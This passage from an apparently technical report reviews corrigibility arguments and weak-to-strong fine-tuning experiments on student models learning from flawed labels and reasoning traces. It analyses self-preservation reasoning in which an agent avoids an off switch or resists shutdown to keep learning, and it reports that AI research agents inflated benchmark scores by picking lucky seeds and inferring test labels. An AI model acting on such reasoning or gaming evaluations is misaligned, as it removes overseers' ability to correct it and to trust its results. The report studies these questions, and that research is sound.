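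The error does harm in half of the faulty cases, so it lowers the average value by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. This is more than the supervisor can gain from all the other cases, since no action is worth more than 2. An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the supervisor can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it starts on the risky one, which gives an average value of 0.9. But the faulty agent will take any route it can find that avoids the point where she can shut it down.

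Carey also criticises the trial-period test of Milli and colleagues, using the example of an agent that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. During the trial, the supervisor keeps ordering the good action, and the agent's model predicts her orders perfectly. The agent passes the test and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action were shutting down, the agent would never shut down. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

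### An agent that has finished learning

Even an agent without such an error might stop deferring once it has learned enough. The off-switch example shows a mild form of this. At 90% confidence, the agent should defer to a supervisor who errs 5% of the time. If its confidence rises to 99%, the break-even error rate drops to 1%, and it should stop deferring even though the supervisor is as reliable as before.

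Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes a stronger argument. An agent considers three possible accounts of what people want and starts acting on one. When its programmers try to switch it off, it infers that one of the other two must be right, but it doesn't know which. Suppose a compromise between those two would be worth 4 to people, and shutting down would be worth 6, because people would then pursue what they actually want. Avoiding shutdown and observing people until the agent knows which account is right would be worth 9. If the agent expects to learn this eventually, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

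Arbital argues that giving an agent uncertainty it can never resolve would not keep it deferring to humans. If human behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal, the agent has no reason to defer. Once it has learned all it can, it will average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had a single fixed goal. Some uncertainty may well remain in practice. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an agent can observe a perfectly rational person's action and remain uncertain of her goal if everything that serves that goal serves another equally well.

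Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which favours the uncertainty approach. In the post's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. It could have good reason to ask people about colours without ever questioning whether to make paperclips.

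The argument matters less if the agent's final estimate would be right. People would then lose little when the agent stopped deferring, since it would do what they want anyway. According to Arbital, this is true, but nobody knows how to specify a starting point from which an agent would reliably learn what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their model, in which the agent learns only from the supervisor's decision. If the agent had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

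### The price of obedience

Absolute obedience has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally turns on a self-driving car's manual mode, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. In both cases, the car should act on its own decisions rather than the passenger's.

But an agent with a bad model would reach the same verdict about a competent adult. Neth makes this point about priors: whether overriding an order looks sensible or alarming depends on whether the agent's prior is reasonable. The off-switch game was meant to remove the need for designers to get such things exactly right.

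Milli and colleagues suggest that agents should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but should err towards obedience for now. In the table above, requiring the agent to defer to a supervisor who is wrong 20% of the time lowers the average value from 8 to 7 but cuts the chance of a bad action from 10% to 2%. That may be a good trade if nobody is sure that the agent's 90% is accurate, or that a bad action loses only 10.

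Designers could instead make the agent less certain, which gives it more reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an underconfident agent is ineffective, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They recommend making its uncertainty accurate. This doesn't answer Carey's objection, because an agent with a faulty model can't calculate how uncertain it should be.

### From modelled agents to trained students

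The agents in these papers have explicit beliefs about the supervisor's preferences and a model of her errors, and they choose actions by calculating expected value. A fine-tuned language model need not do any of this. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such decision rules. If a student keeps its old answer after training on a contrary label, it may have been trained too briefly to change it, rather than having estimated the supervisor's reliability.

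In fine-tuning, the student also doesn't ordinarily choose whether to obey. The training algorithm changes the student's weights to make the supervisor's labels more likely, so the proofs about an agent's incentive to accept or avoid correction don't apply directly. They more closely fit a deployed model that receives an instruction it could override (see the section on corrections given in the prompt).

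The arithmetic still gives a standard for judging a student's behaviour. A student that weighed intentions this way would respond to the supervisor's error rate, and would also accept more corrections when wrongly ignoring one would do more harm. A student that falls back on its prior regardless would not respond to either the error rate or the potential harm.

The problem of missing features also arises when the student has no explicit model of the supervisor. However it was trained, a student that doesn't connect step-free access with the choice of hotel can't learn from a single booking that access was the reason for it. A large language model has probably encountered the idea in pretraining, but it still has to recognise that the idea explains this label.

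## Students trained on a weaker model's labels

In the standard weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor makes many mistakes but no deliberate corrections, so we can't use the results to compare how students respond to the two. The results do show how often students copy wrong labels and how often they reject right ones.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The tasks came from three areas:

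- 22 public language datasets, turned into yes-or-no questions on topics such as science, sentiment and ethics
- chess puzzles, where the model has to name the best move
- reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, using data collected for ChatGPT

On the language tasks, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. In chess, PGR could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near 0 with the smallest supervisors and fell as the student grew. In reward modelling, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

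When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, some of the chess students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. A student that relied on what it already knew would have matched the untuned model, so the training probably made these students more likely to play the supervisor's bad moves, as we would expect if they were imitating it.

### How often students copy errors

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor, separately for items where the supervisor was right and items where it was wrong. On yes-or-no questions, these two rates fix the student's accuracy. If the supervisor's accuracy is *w*, and the student matches a fraction *r* of its right answers and a fraction *e* of its wrong ones, then

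agreement = *wr* + (1 − *w*)*e*

student's accuracy = *wr* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*)

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time (*w* = 0.7), and the student reproduces 90% of its correct labels (*r* = 0.9) and 60% of its wrong ones (*e* = 0.6). Agreement is then 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81, and the student's accuracy is 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75. The student is five percentage points more accurate than its supervisor, even though it copies most of the supervisor's errors. Agreement can exceed the supervisor's accuracy only if the student copies some errors. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy after plain fine-tuning, in all three areas and at every model size.

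Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them and the same training objective. A larger model may be better at working out what a supervisor wants, but its prior is also right more often and probably more confident, so both explanations predict this result. How often students matched the supervisor's correct labels doesn't help to decide between the explanations, because the students would have gotten most of those items right anyway.

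Students copied their supervisor's labels more as training went on. In reward modelling with a large gap between the models, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the student had seen every example once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.05 there and by about 0.15 on the language tasks, but an experimenter needs correct labels to find that peak. A student that used the labels as evidence of an intention should have become surer of that intention as it saw more of them. These students seem to have learned something useful early and then moved towards imitating the labels.

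### Errors that are easy to copy

An appendix to the paper varies the kind of error while holding the number of errors fixed. In one experiment, the student was a linear classifier that used features from a frozen language model, and the supervisor was a classifier that used only some of those features. The student could therefore reproduce every mistake the supervisor made, and it was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When Burns and colleagues instead trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's error rate, the student became much more accurate than the labels.

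They then combined random and systematic mistakes by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor was before the flips, so it had ignored the random flips but kept the systematic mistakes. This result, like the smoothing in linear regression, fits neither explanation.

Fine-tuned language models were just as sensitive to the type of error. When all the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster than they learned a weak model's natural errors. When the errors were random, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

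In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answers trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the answer as someone's own opinion and asked what the model thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The questions, the labels and the student's knowledge of the subject were unchanged, so a student relying only on its priors would have scored as before. This is strong evidence that students ignore errors partly because the errors are hard to predict. It is less clearly evidence against intent-tracking, since the labels always matched the stated opinion and a student might reasonably have concluded that its task was to agree.

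### Rewarding the student's own confidence

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added the confidence term mentioned at the start of this report. It works in four steps.

1. The student gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The method rounds that probability to 1 if it is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. It sets the threshold so that half the items in each training batch round to 1.
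3. It mixes the rounded answer with the supervisor's label: target = (1 − α) × label + α × rounded answer.
4. The student trains towards this target instead of the original label.

The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose a large student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, above the threshold, and the supervisor's label gives it 0.1. When α reaches its full value of 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, so the student is still trained to answer "yes". Even a supervisor certain of "no" would only lower the target to 0.75. A contrary label can bring the target below 0.5 only while α is below 0.5, which for the largest students is about the first 13% of training. After that, the student changes its answer to an item only if training on *other* items changes it.

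The target depends only on the student's probability, the label and the threshold. A slip and a deliberate correction therefore produce the same target if they carry the same label and the student disagrees with both equally strongly. This means the added term can't favour the supervisor's intent over the student's prior. It strengthens whichever answer the student already favours, whether that is the correction or the old answer.

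Adding this term raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, mostly because students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few settings, students agreed with the correct answers more than with the labels they had trained on. The term made results slightly worse for smaller students.

The method works by discounting labels that contradict the student, so the student's own answers must have been better than the labels on most disputed items. This supports the prior-driven explanation for students trained this way. It supports it less clearly for students trained without the extra term, because they copied many more errors.

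EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with open models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Every model was almost perfect on four of the 25 datasets, and the student outperformed its supervisor on all of the other 21. The confidence term helped on 16 of those 21, but the improvement was not statistically significant in either of two tests (*p* = 0.135 and 0.079). EleutherAI estimates that the original results also show little effect at these model sizes.

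The team also tried dropping the 10% of labels that most strongly contradicted a simple classifier trained on the student's activations. The student did worse than with plain training, so some of the dropped labels were probably worth keeping.

### Right labels that students reject

Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, looked more closely at disagreements between students and their labels. They used eight datasets covering skills such as arithmetic, planning and fact-checking, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They had each trained student answer the items it had trained on, then compared its answers with the labels.

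Students gave the same answer as their supervisor on most items, including some that both got wrong. When only one of them was right, it was more often the student. Zhou and colleagues conclude that students learn "the task's intent and rules" rather than only replicating the weak model. But the students also got some items wrong that the supervisor had labelled correctly, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

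The counts would be the same if students had kept their old answers wherever their confidence was high. Whether the result was good or bad would then depend on whether the old answer was right.

A second experiment counts against the idea that the student relies only on what it knew before training. Zhou and colleagues had the trained student relabel the data, then trained a new student on the result. The new labels were more accurate than the supervisor's, yet the new student did worse than the first. Training on a mix of both sets of labels worked better than training on the student's alone, but worse than training on the supervisor's alone. The weak labels evidently contained something useful that the student's own answers lacked. Zhou and colleagues think it was variety, because training a model on its own answers makes it more confident in the answers it already gives.

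Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide the numbers that come closest to uptake rates. They trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks, with the confidence-weighted method. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
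| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The student started out about four points less accurate than its supervisor and finished about three points more accurate, so it must have learned from the labels rather than only falling back on its earlier answers.

A student trained on a weaker model's labels may have learned little more than what the questions meant. Goel and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions where the weak supervisor disagreed with a second student, which was trained on correct labels. When the supervisor was wrong and the second student was right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time, so it copied 28.1% of the supervisor's errors. When the supervisor was right and the second student was wrong, the weakly supervised student gave the supervisor's answer 42.2% of the time. It therefore agreed with the supervisor 14 points more often when the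 supervisor was right, but still disagreed on more than half of those questions.

The 14-point difference may not reflect intent, because the items aren't matched. If a student gets a question wrong even after training on correct labels, the question is probably hard for it, so its prior there may be weak and easy to overturn. A student that relies on its priors, and is more confident on some questions than others, could therefore show the same difference. Goel and colleagues conclude that on unseen items the student "falls back more often to its initial priors" than on training items. Their training method encourages this because it rewards the student for its own confident answers.

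### What the weak labels teach

An experiment on the student's activations gives some idea of what it learned. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe on correct labels to read answers from the largest models' activations ("strong model") in three conditions:

- with the pretrained model left as it was, the probe was right 72% of the time
- after fine-tuning on the *weak* labels, it was right 78% of the time
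- for comparison, fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels, without a probe, gave 82%

Training on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. The probe also did noticeably better than the weakly supervised student's own answers, so the activations distinguished some cases that the student answered incorrectly. In a related result, Yao and colleagues found that, across pretraining checkpoints, students gained more from weak labels when their activations represented concepts as linear directions.

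In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, students outperformed their supervisor without any previously learned answers to recall. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were two newer vision models that had never seen a category label. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, for PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. Pretraining had presumably taught the students which images were alike, and AlexNet's labels supplied the categories. The result fits a broad version of the prior-driven explanation, in which the prior is a way of grouping things rather than a set of answers, and a limited version of the intent-tracking explanation, in which the student learns which task the supervisor intends.

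### Mistakes that both models share

A student can reject its supervisor's errors only where it disagrees with them. Goel and colleagues measured how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracies would predict, and found that students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). The correlation weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap between the models, but remained significant. This agrees with the misfit theorem, although Goel and colleagues measured similarity before training and the theorem concerns disagreement after training.

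They also compared 130 language models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a strong supervisor's labels will more often match the student's own errors. The uptake rate excludes these cases because the label agrees with the student's prior.

Using a third model to check the labels may not help. When Goel and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers, the graders gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. A third model similar to the supervisor could therefore miss the mistakes that the student most needs corrected.

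### Methods that choose which labels to believe

Several newer methods estimate how reliable each label is. *Trust Functions* (2026), for example, trains small networks on internal activations to identify which weak labels are correct. Anthropic's project with AI research agents produced a range of such methods, and their designs show how much a high PGR can depend on the prior.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Anthropic reports that their best method, which scored 0.97 on chat preferences, scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, two tasks the agents hadn't worked on. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's predictions from before training, which were much weaker on code.

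The method that scored 0.78 treats the supervisor as a noisy channel, which takes in the true answer and outputs a label that is sometimes wrong. The method has five steps.

1. Ask the untrained student for its preference several times, with different wordings and with the two replies in both orders. The average serves as the prior.
2. Describe each item by four features: the supervisor's confidence, the student's average preference, how stable that preference is, and whether the label agrees with it.
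3. Estimate from these features how often the supervisor errs on items of each kind. No correct labels are available, so the method looks for the error rates that best account for the weak labels.
4. Combine the prior with the label by Bayes' rule.
5. Train the student on the resulting probabilities, then repeat the estimate twice with the trained student's predictions.

A single contrary label reverses a confident prior only when the estimated error rate is low. If reply A has a prior probability of 95% and the label is B, the probability of A falls to 89% when the estimated error rate is 30%, and to 28% when it is 2%.

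Three of the four features depend on the student's own preferences, so the method may mistake frequent corrections for errors and discard them.

At production scale, the method gained only 0.5 points on Claude Sonnet 4 because the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited those preferences badly, since they asked only for a one-letter answer.

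Another of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, relies on the supervisor even less. It searches the student's activations for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones, without using any labels. The search doesn't show which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then gives almost no weight to labels that disagree with the direction, trains the student briefly on the rest, and adjusts it to be confident and consistent. The supervisor's labels help define the task but have almost no effect on the answer to a particular item.

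A method that scored 0.75 might handle some corrections better. It favours labels that match those of similar examples, so it could keep a consistent set of "urgent" labels on messages about the recalled kettle. It could also keep the same labels if they came from someone who had misread the guidelines.

All these scores may be inflated, because the agents could submit as many entries as they liked, and some picked lucky random seeds or worked out test labels from the scores. The maths and coding results are better evidence than the chat scores, because the agents didn't develop the methods on maths or coding tasks.

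### Which answers count as correct

Nearly all these experiments score the student against answers that its pretraining already supports. Burns and colleagues note that simple science questions like those in their tests very probably appeared in the pretraining data in some form. For their largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. A student that falls back on its prior would succeed on such a test, so the prior-driven explanation predicts a high PGR.

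Reward modelling is a partial exception, because the target is what particular people preferred and not a widely known fact. It also had the lowest PGR. Burns and colleagues raised it by 0.1 to 0.2 by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, including the replies that people had ranked worst, but not the rankings themselves. This added no information about what people wanted, so the improvement came from a change in what the student had learned before training on the weak model's labels. But reward modelling also differs from the language tasks in other ways, and Burns and colleagues do not explain the difference in results.

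None of these findings favours intent-tracking over the prior-driven explanation, except in the limited sense that students learn from the labels which task to do. A small change in scoring could make such experiments more informative. In one test of error types, Burns and colleagues flipped the labels on the items that a correctly trained strong model answered most confidently and correctly, and they counted a student as successful if it ignored the flipped labels. If the supervisor had wanted those changes, a student that ignored them would have been rejecting its supervisor's corrections.

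## Students trained on wrong reasoning traces

Unlike a yes-or-no label, a reasoning trace can be partly right, so a student that copies one may learn something useful even when the final answer is wrong. To find out what students learn from bad traces, researchers have trained them on solutions with wrong final answers, solutions with wrong steps, and solutions that belong to a different problem.

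### Traces that end in a wrong answer

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models, the students, on smaller models' solutions to competition maths problems. Unlike the students, the smaller models had already been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Yuan and colleagues trained one copy of each student on the solutions with wrong final answers, one on those with correct final answers and one on all of them. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five tests, four in maths and one in science.

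| Student | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student before training | Wrong answers only | All traces | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 30.86 | 30.71 | 43.77 | 45.57 | 50.76 |
| 14B | 7B | 50.47 | 35.91 | 50.28 | 50.02 | 53.18 |
| 32B | 14B | 54.71 | 38.92 | 55.94 | 58.73 | 59.83 |

(The paper's text gives 53.53% for the 14B student with correct answers only, but its five test scores average 53.18%.)

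With only wrong-answer traces, the students made 65% to 83% of the gain they made with correct-answer traces. The comparison is rough because the supervisors presumably failed on the harder problems, and Yuan and colleagues don't give the number of traces in each set. Only the 7B student clearly outperformed its supervisor after training on wrong-answer traces. The other two supervisors were smaller than their students but started out about 15 points more accurate than the students, who ended up roughly level with them.

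Part of the gain probably came from learning how to present an answer. Before training, the 7B student scored 14.14% on GPQA, a four-option science test on which guessing would give about 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the student often gave no usable answer. It scored 35.86% after training on maths traces with wrong answers, and 33.33% after training on traces with correct answers.

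Students can also learn how to approach a problem from the traces. One problem in the paper reduces to finding the last digit of 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰. The supervisor got as far as this sum but wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0 instead of 5, so it answered 0 when the correct answer was 5. Before training, the student set the problem up wrongly and wrote a short program instead of reasoning. After training, it followed its supervisor's structure and did the arithmetic correctly. It may have inferred that the supervisor meant to calculate correctly, or it may simply have been able to get the last digit of 5¹⁰ right.

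Training on a weaker supervisor's traces made the student worse. The supervisor, a 0.5B model, solved only 32.2% of the problems in MATH500, one of the maths tests. When the 7B student trained on all of the supervisor's traces, the student's accuracy on that test fell from 60.2% to 52.0%. A student that relied on what it already knew wherever the traces were wrong would have stayed at about 60%. Training on only the traces with correct answers raised accuracy to 69.2%, so most of the drop seems to have come from the traces with wrong answers.

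### How much of a wrong trace is wrong

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read some wrong-answer traces to see what students could learn from them. Their traces came from Gemma-2-27B, which is larger than any of their students, so this was not weak-to-strong training. They compared these traces with correct solutions written by people. The table gives the best accuracy (%) that one student, Gemma-2-2B, reached on each task.

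| Task | Human-written, correct | Model-written, wrong answer | Model-written, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH) | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Number puzzles (Countdown) | – | 16 | 36 |

The differences on MATH are small, but the average over five training runs put the three sets in the same order.

In one of the school maths problems, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags. One bag tears and loses half its sugar, and the question is how much remains. The wrong trace has four steps. The first three correctly show that each bag held 6 kilos, that 3 kilos fell out, and that the torn bag still holds 3. The fourth counts the other three bags as 3 kilos each, which gives 12 instead of 21. A student can learn from the three correct steps.

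Chandra and colleagues found only minor problems in six of ten wrong-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B, and faulty reasoning in four of ten traces with correct answers. The samples are small, but they suggest that the two training sets differed less than their names imply.

Wrong traces did more harm in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example making 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. All three students that Chandra and colleagues tested on it scored much higher after training on correct traces (34% to 38%) than after training on wrong ones (16% to 21%).

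To see how much error a student could tolerate, Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B for solutions in which every step was wrong. One of these works out how many lemons go into four gallons of lemonade by multiplying by a square root and dividing by a cube root. They mixed such solutions with correct-answer traces and trained Gemma-2-2B on the result. Its accuracy on MATH was:

- 23% with no nonsense solutions
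- 18% when they made up a quarter of the data
- 14% at half
- 12% at three quarters
- 8% when all the solutions were nonsense

The untrained student scored 12% with no worked examples in its prompt, so training only on nonsense removed some of the ability it started with.

### Traces in familiar wording

Chandra and colleagues attribute the advantage of model-written traces partly to their closeness to the student's distribution, meaning how likely the student would be to write the same text. They estimate this from the training loss at the start of fine-tuning, which is lower when the student predicts the text better. For Gemma-2-2B, this loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 to 0.58 on the model-written ones.

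Gemma-2-27B then reworded the human solutions without changing the steps. The rewording raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, which was the 9B model's best result with any of the traces.

Rewording may also have helped partly by teaching the students to state their answers clearly. In the paper's example, the reworded solution ends with a standard sentence that states the final answer, which the original lacks. Closeness also can't be enough by itself, because students trained on the nonsense solutions did far worse than those trained on the good ones, even though the nonsense solutions had about the same starting loss (0.59).

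If wording does matter, a student's prior affects both which answers it favours and how easily it learns from a trace, whether the trace is right or wrong. Deliberate corrections could then be harder for the student to learn from when people write them in their own words. This is a guess, because nobody in this study was trying to correct the student.

### Students with no pretraining

The students in both studies had learned a good deal of maths before they saw any bad traces, so they could have relied on that knowledge where the traces were wrong. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) removed this possibility by training a small Qwen architecture from random weights to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

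Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing each cell the algorithm considered, its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal. For a *swapped* version of the data, Valmeekam and colleagues moved every trace to a different maze but kept each correct path with its original maze.

On mazes like those in its training data, the student found a valid path 10.0% of the time after training without traces, 79.9% with the right traces and 83.3% with swapped ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained separate students on another type of maze, which can contain loops. On new mazes of that type, these students found a valid path 56.2% of the time after training with the right traces and 89.1% with swapped ones.

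These students had no pretrained answers to draw on, so a pretrained prior can't explain why irrelevant traces did no harm. The students imitated those traces rather than ignoring them. After training on swapped data, they never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze they were given. They also imitated the paths in their training data, which were all correct, so they could do well without rejecting anything.

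It is unclear why writing an irrelevant trace helps. Valmeekam and colleagues think that consistency matters more than meaning. When they raised the share of swapped traces from none to all, accuracy first fell and then recovered. Perhaps a student trained on a mixture doesn't learn when to rely on the trace it is writing. They also report largely the same pattern after fine-tuning a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model, so pretrained students may tolerate bad traces partly for reasons unrelated to their priors.

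The benefit does not extend to every task. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from random weights on computer-generated school maths problems. One problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of certain organs in each manatee, along with an irrelevant fact about walruses. The model must work out how many of those organs the marsh contains. A program can check every step of the solution. The training problems needed up to 15 operations. The table shows accuracy (%) for different kinds of trace.

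| Training traces | All problems up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

Here, traces from another problem were worse than no traces. The 81.7% comes mostly from short problems. On the longest problems, these students did little better than a model that always answers zero, which would score about 15%. Partly scrambled traces were still useful, presumably because the intact sentences at the end belonged to the right problem.

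The students reproduced the flaws even when their answers were right. The student trained with 10% scrambling began its own traces with a jumble of words and numbers but answered almost every problem in the training range correctly.

Students also learned to take needless steps. Puduppully and colleagues trained some of them on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, including irrelevant ones. On 15-operation problems, these students calculated an average of 2.45 unneeded quantities, and only 40.2% of their traces contained none. When a student was trained on traces with no needless steps, 99.9% of its traces contained no unneeded quantities.

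Even that student had picked up a habit from its training, where the question always asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When Puduppully and colleagues changed the question to ask for a randomly chosen quantity, the share of correct answers with needless steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant facts. Roughly 90% or more of the extra quantities were steps toward the one the original question had asked for. The student mostly followed the new question, but it sometimes also calculated toward the last quantity, as it had in training.

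### Errors inserted by a script

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) varied the errors more systematically, using a pretrained student, OLMo-2-1B. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is the imitation training used in the studies above.) They collected wrong solutions to GSM8K problems from an early version of the student and identified six common kinds of mistake, such as using the wrong operator or forgetting a step. A script then inserted one kind of mistake into correct solutions and carried the wrong number through to the end.

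In one problem, 12 students have brown eyes and make up two-thirds of a class, so the class has 12 × 3/2 = 18 students. An operator error changes the calculation to 12 × 3 × 2 = 72.

Misra and colleagues varied the kind of mistake, its position (first or last equation), and the share of traces affected (10% to 100%). They also varied whether the steps, the final answer or both were wrong. Including an uncorrupted control, they tested 361 settings. A problem counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was correct.

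After imitation training, average accuracy was 43.61% with no corrupted traces and 13.80% when every trace was corrupted. The student solved 21.99% of problems in a single attempt before training, so training on only corrupted traces made it less accurate. In the worst setting, its accuracy was almost zero.

Traces with correct steps and a wrong final answer did the most damage, and traces with wrong steps and a correct final answer did the least. Students were graded only on the final answer, so one that has learned to calculate the correct answer, such as 18, and then write a wrong one, such as 72, will fail every problem, however well it reasons.

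These students copied many errors, which is evidence against the idea that students generally fall back on their priors. It is weaker evidence against the idea that students track the supervisor's intent, because a student that sees an operator error in every trace has some reason to think the supervisor wants it. Similarly, repeated "urgent" labels on messages about a kettle can justify a change of mind about what the supervisor considers urgent.

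Yuan and colleagues' students improved when trained on wrong-answer traces, but the student in this experiment lost accuracy. Their students were at least seven times larger. Their supervisors also made varied, natural mistakes in solutions that may have been mostly sound, whereas the script used here made the same kind of mistake throughout each dataset and carried it into later steps. Either student size or the type of mistake could explain the different results, and no experiment in this report tests them separately.

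### Recovery with correct rewards

After the imitation stage, Misra and colleagues trained each student with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The student writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. If two of the eight are right, training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. This brought average accuracy to about 60% at every level of corruption. Even in the worst setting, the student ended only 1.83 points below the one that had started with uncorrupted traces.

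The student recovered because it was rewarded using the correct answers to all 7,473 training problems, not because it worked out by itself which traces were wrong. These rewards were in effect a second supervisor, far more reliable than the first, and provided thousands of anchor labels. The result shows that the damage can be undone when someone knows the right answers, but people supervising a much stronger model often won't know them. And if the first supervisor had wanted the unusual steps, the same rewards would have trained the student out of them. The next section covers rewards that are themselves random or wrong.

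Rewarding correct answers may not repair the reasoning either. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to their maze students, the accuracy of one trained on swapped traces rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, but it never wrote a valid trace. The accuracy of a student trained on the right traces for mazes with loops rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

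The imitation stage still mattered in Misra and colleagues' experiment. With reinforcement learning alone, the student reached only 35.00% accuracy. When it first imitated eight tiny examples that showed only the form of a solution (a three-line trace and a final answer), its final accuracy rose to 69.30%, even though each example contained a false sum such as 655 + 115 = 26. Starting instead with thousands of correct full solutions gave 60.71%.

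Examples with true sums did as well at their best (69.82%) as those with false sums, although a set of only eight true examples gave 60.93%. The errors themselves therefore probably weren't what helped. Both kinds of example could teach the student where to reason and where to put the answer, but the mathematical content had to come from the rewards and from what the student could already do. Even without the imitation stage, the student trained by reinforcement learning solved 80.1% of problems given 32 attempts at each, so it could already find many of the solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that extensive training on full solutions narrowed the range of approaches the student tried later.

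### Failed attempts labelled as failures

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also pairs a weak supervisor with a more reliable judge. Its models are agents that complete a task through a series of actions. A weak agent attempts each task many times, and the environment scores each attempt between 0 and 1.

Their method merges attempts that begin the same way into a tree. Suppose two attempts to buy a shirt online both find the right product, but one then selects the wrong size. The tree branches at the choice of size, and the method trains the strong model to prefer the higher-scoring branch. In a second version, a search procedure picks a high-scoring path through the tree, and the strong model learns to imitate only that path.

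Ye and colleagues report that the student can outperform the same model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations. But the student doesn't have to infer which attempts were mistakes, because the scores identify them. In their theoretical analysis, they assume that some policy available to the student both outperforms the expert-trained model and agrees with every preference in the training data. This assumption mostly rules out misleading scores. A student could benefit from failures that are scored this way and still copy the same failures if they had no scores.

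### When the supervisor wants the odd step

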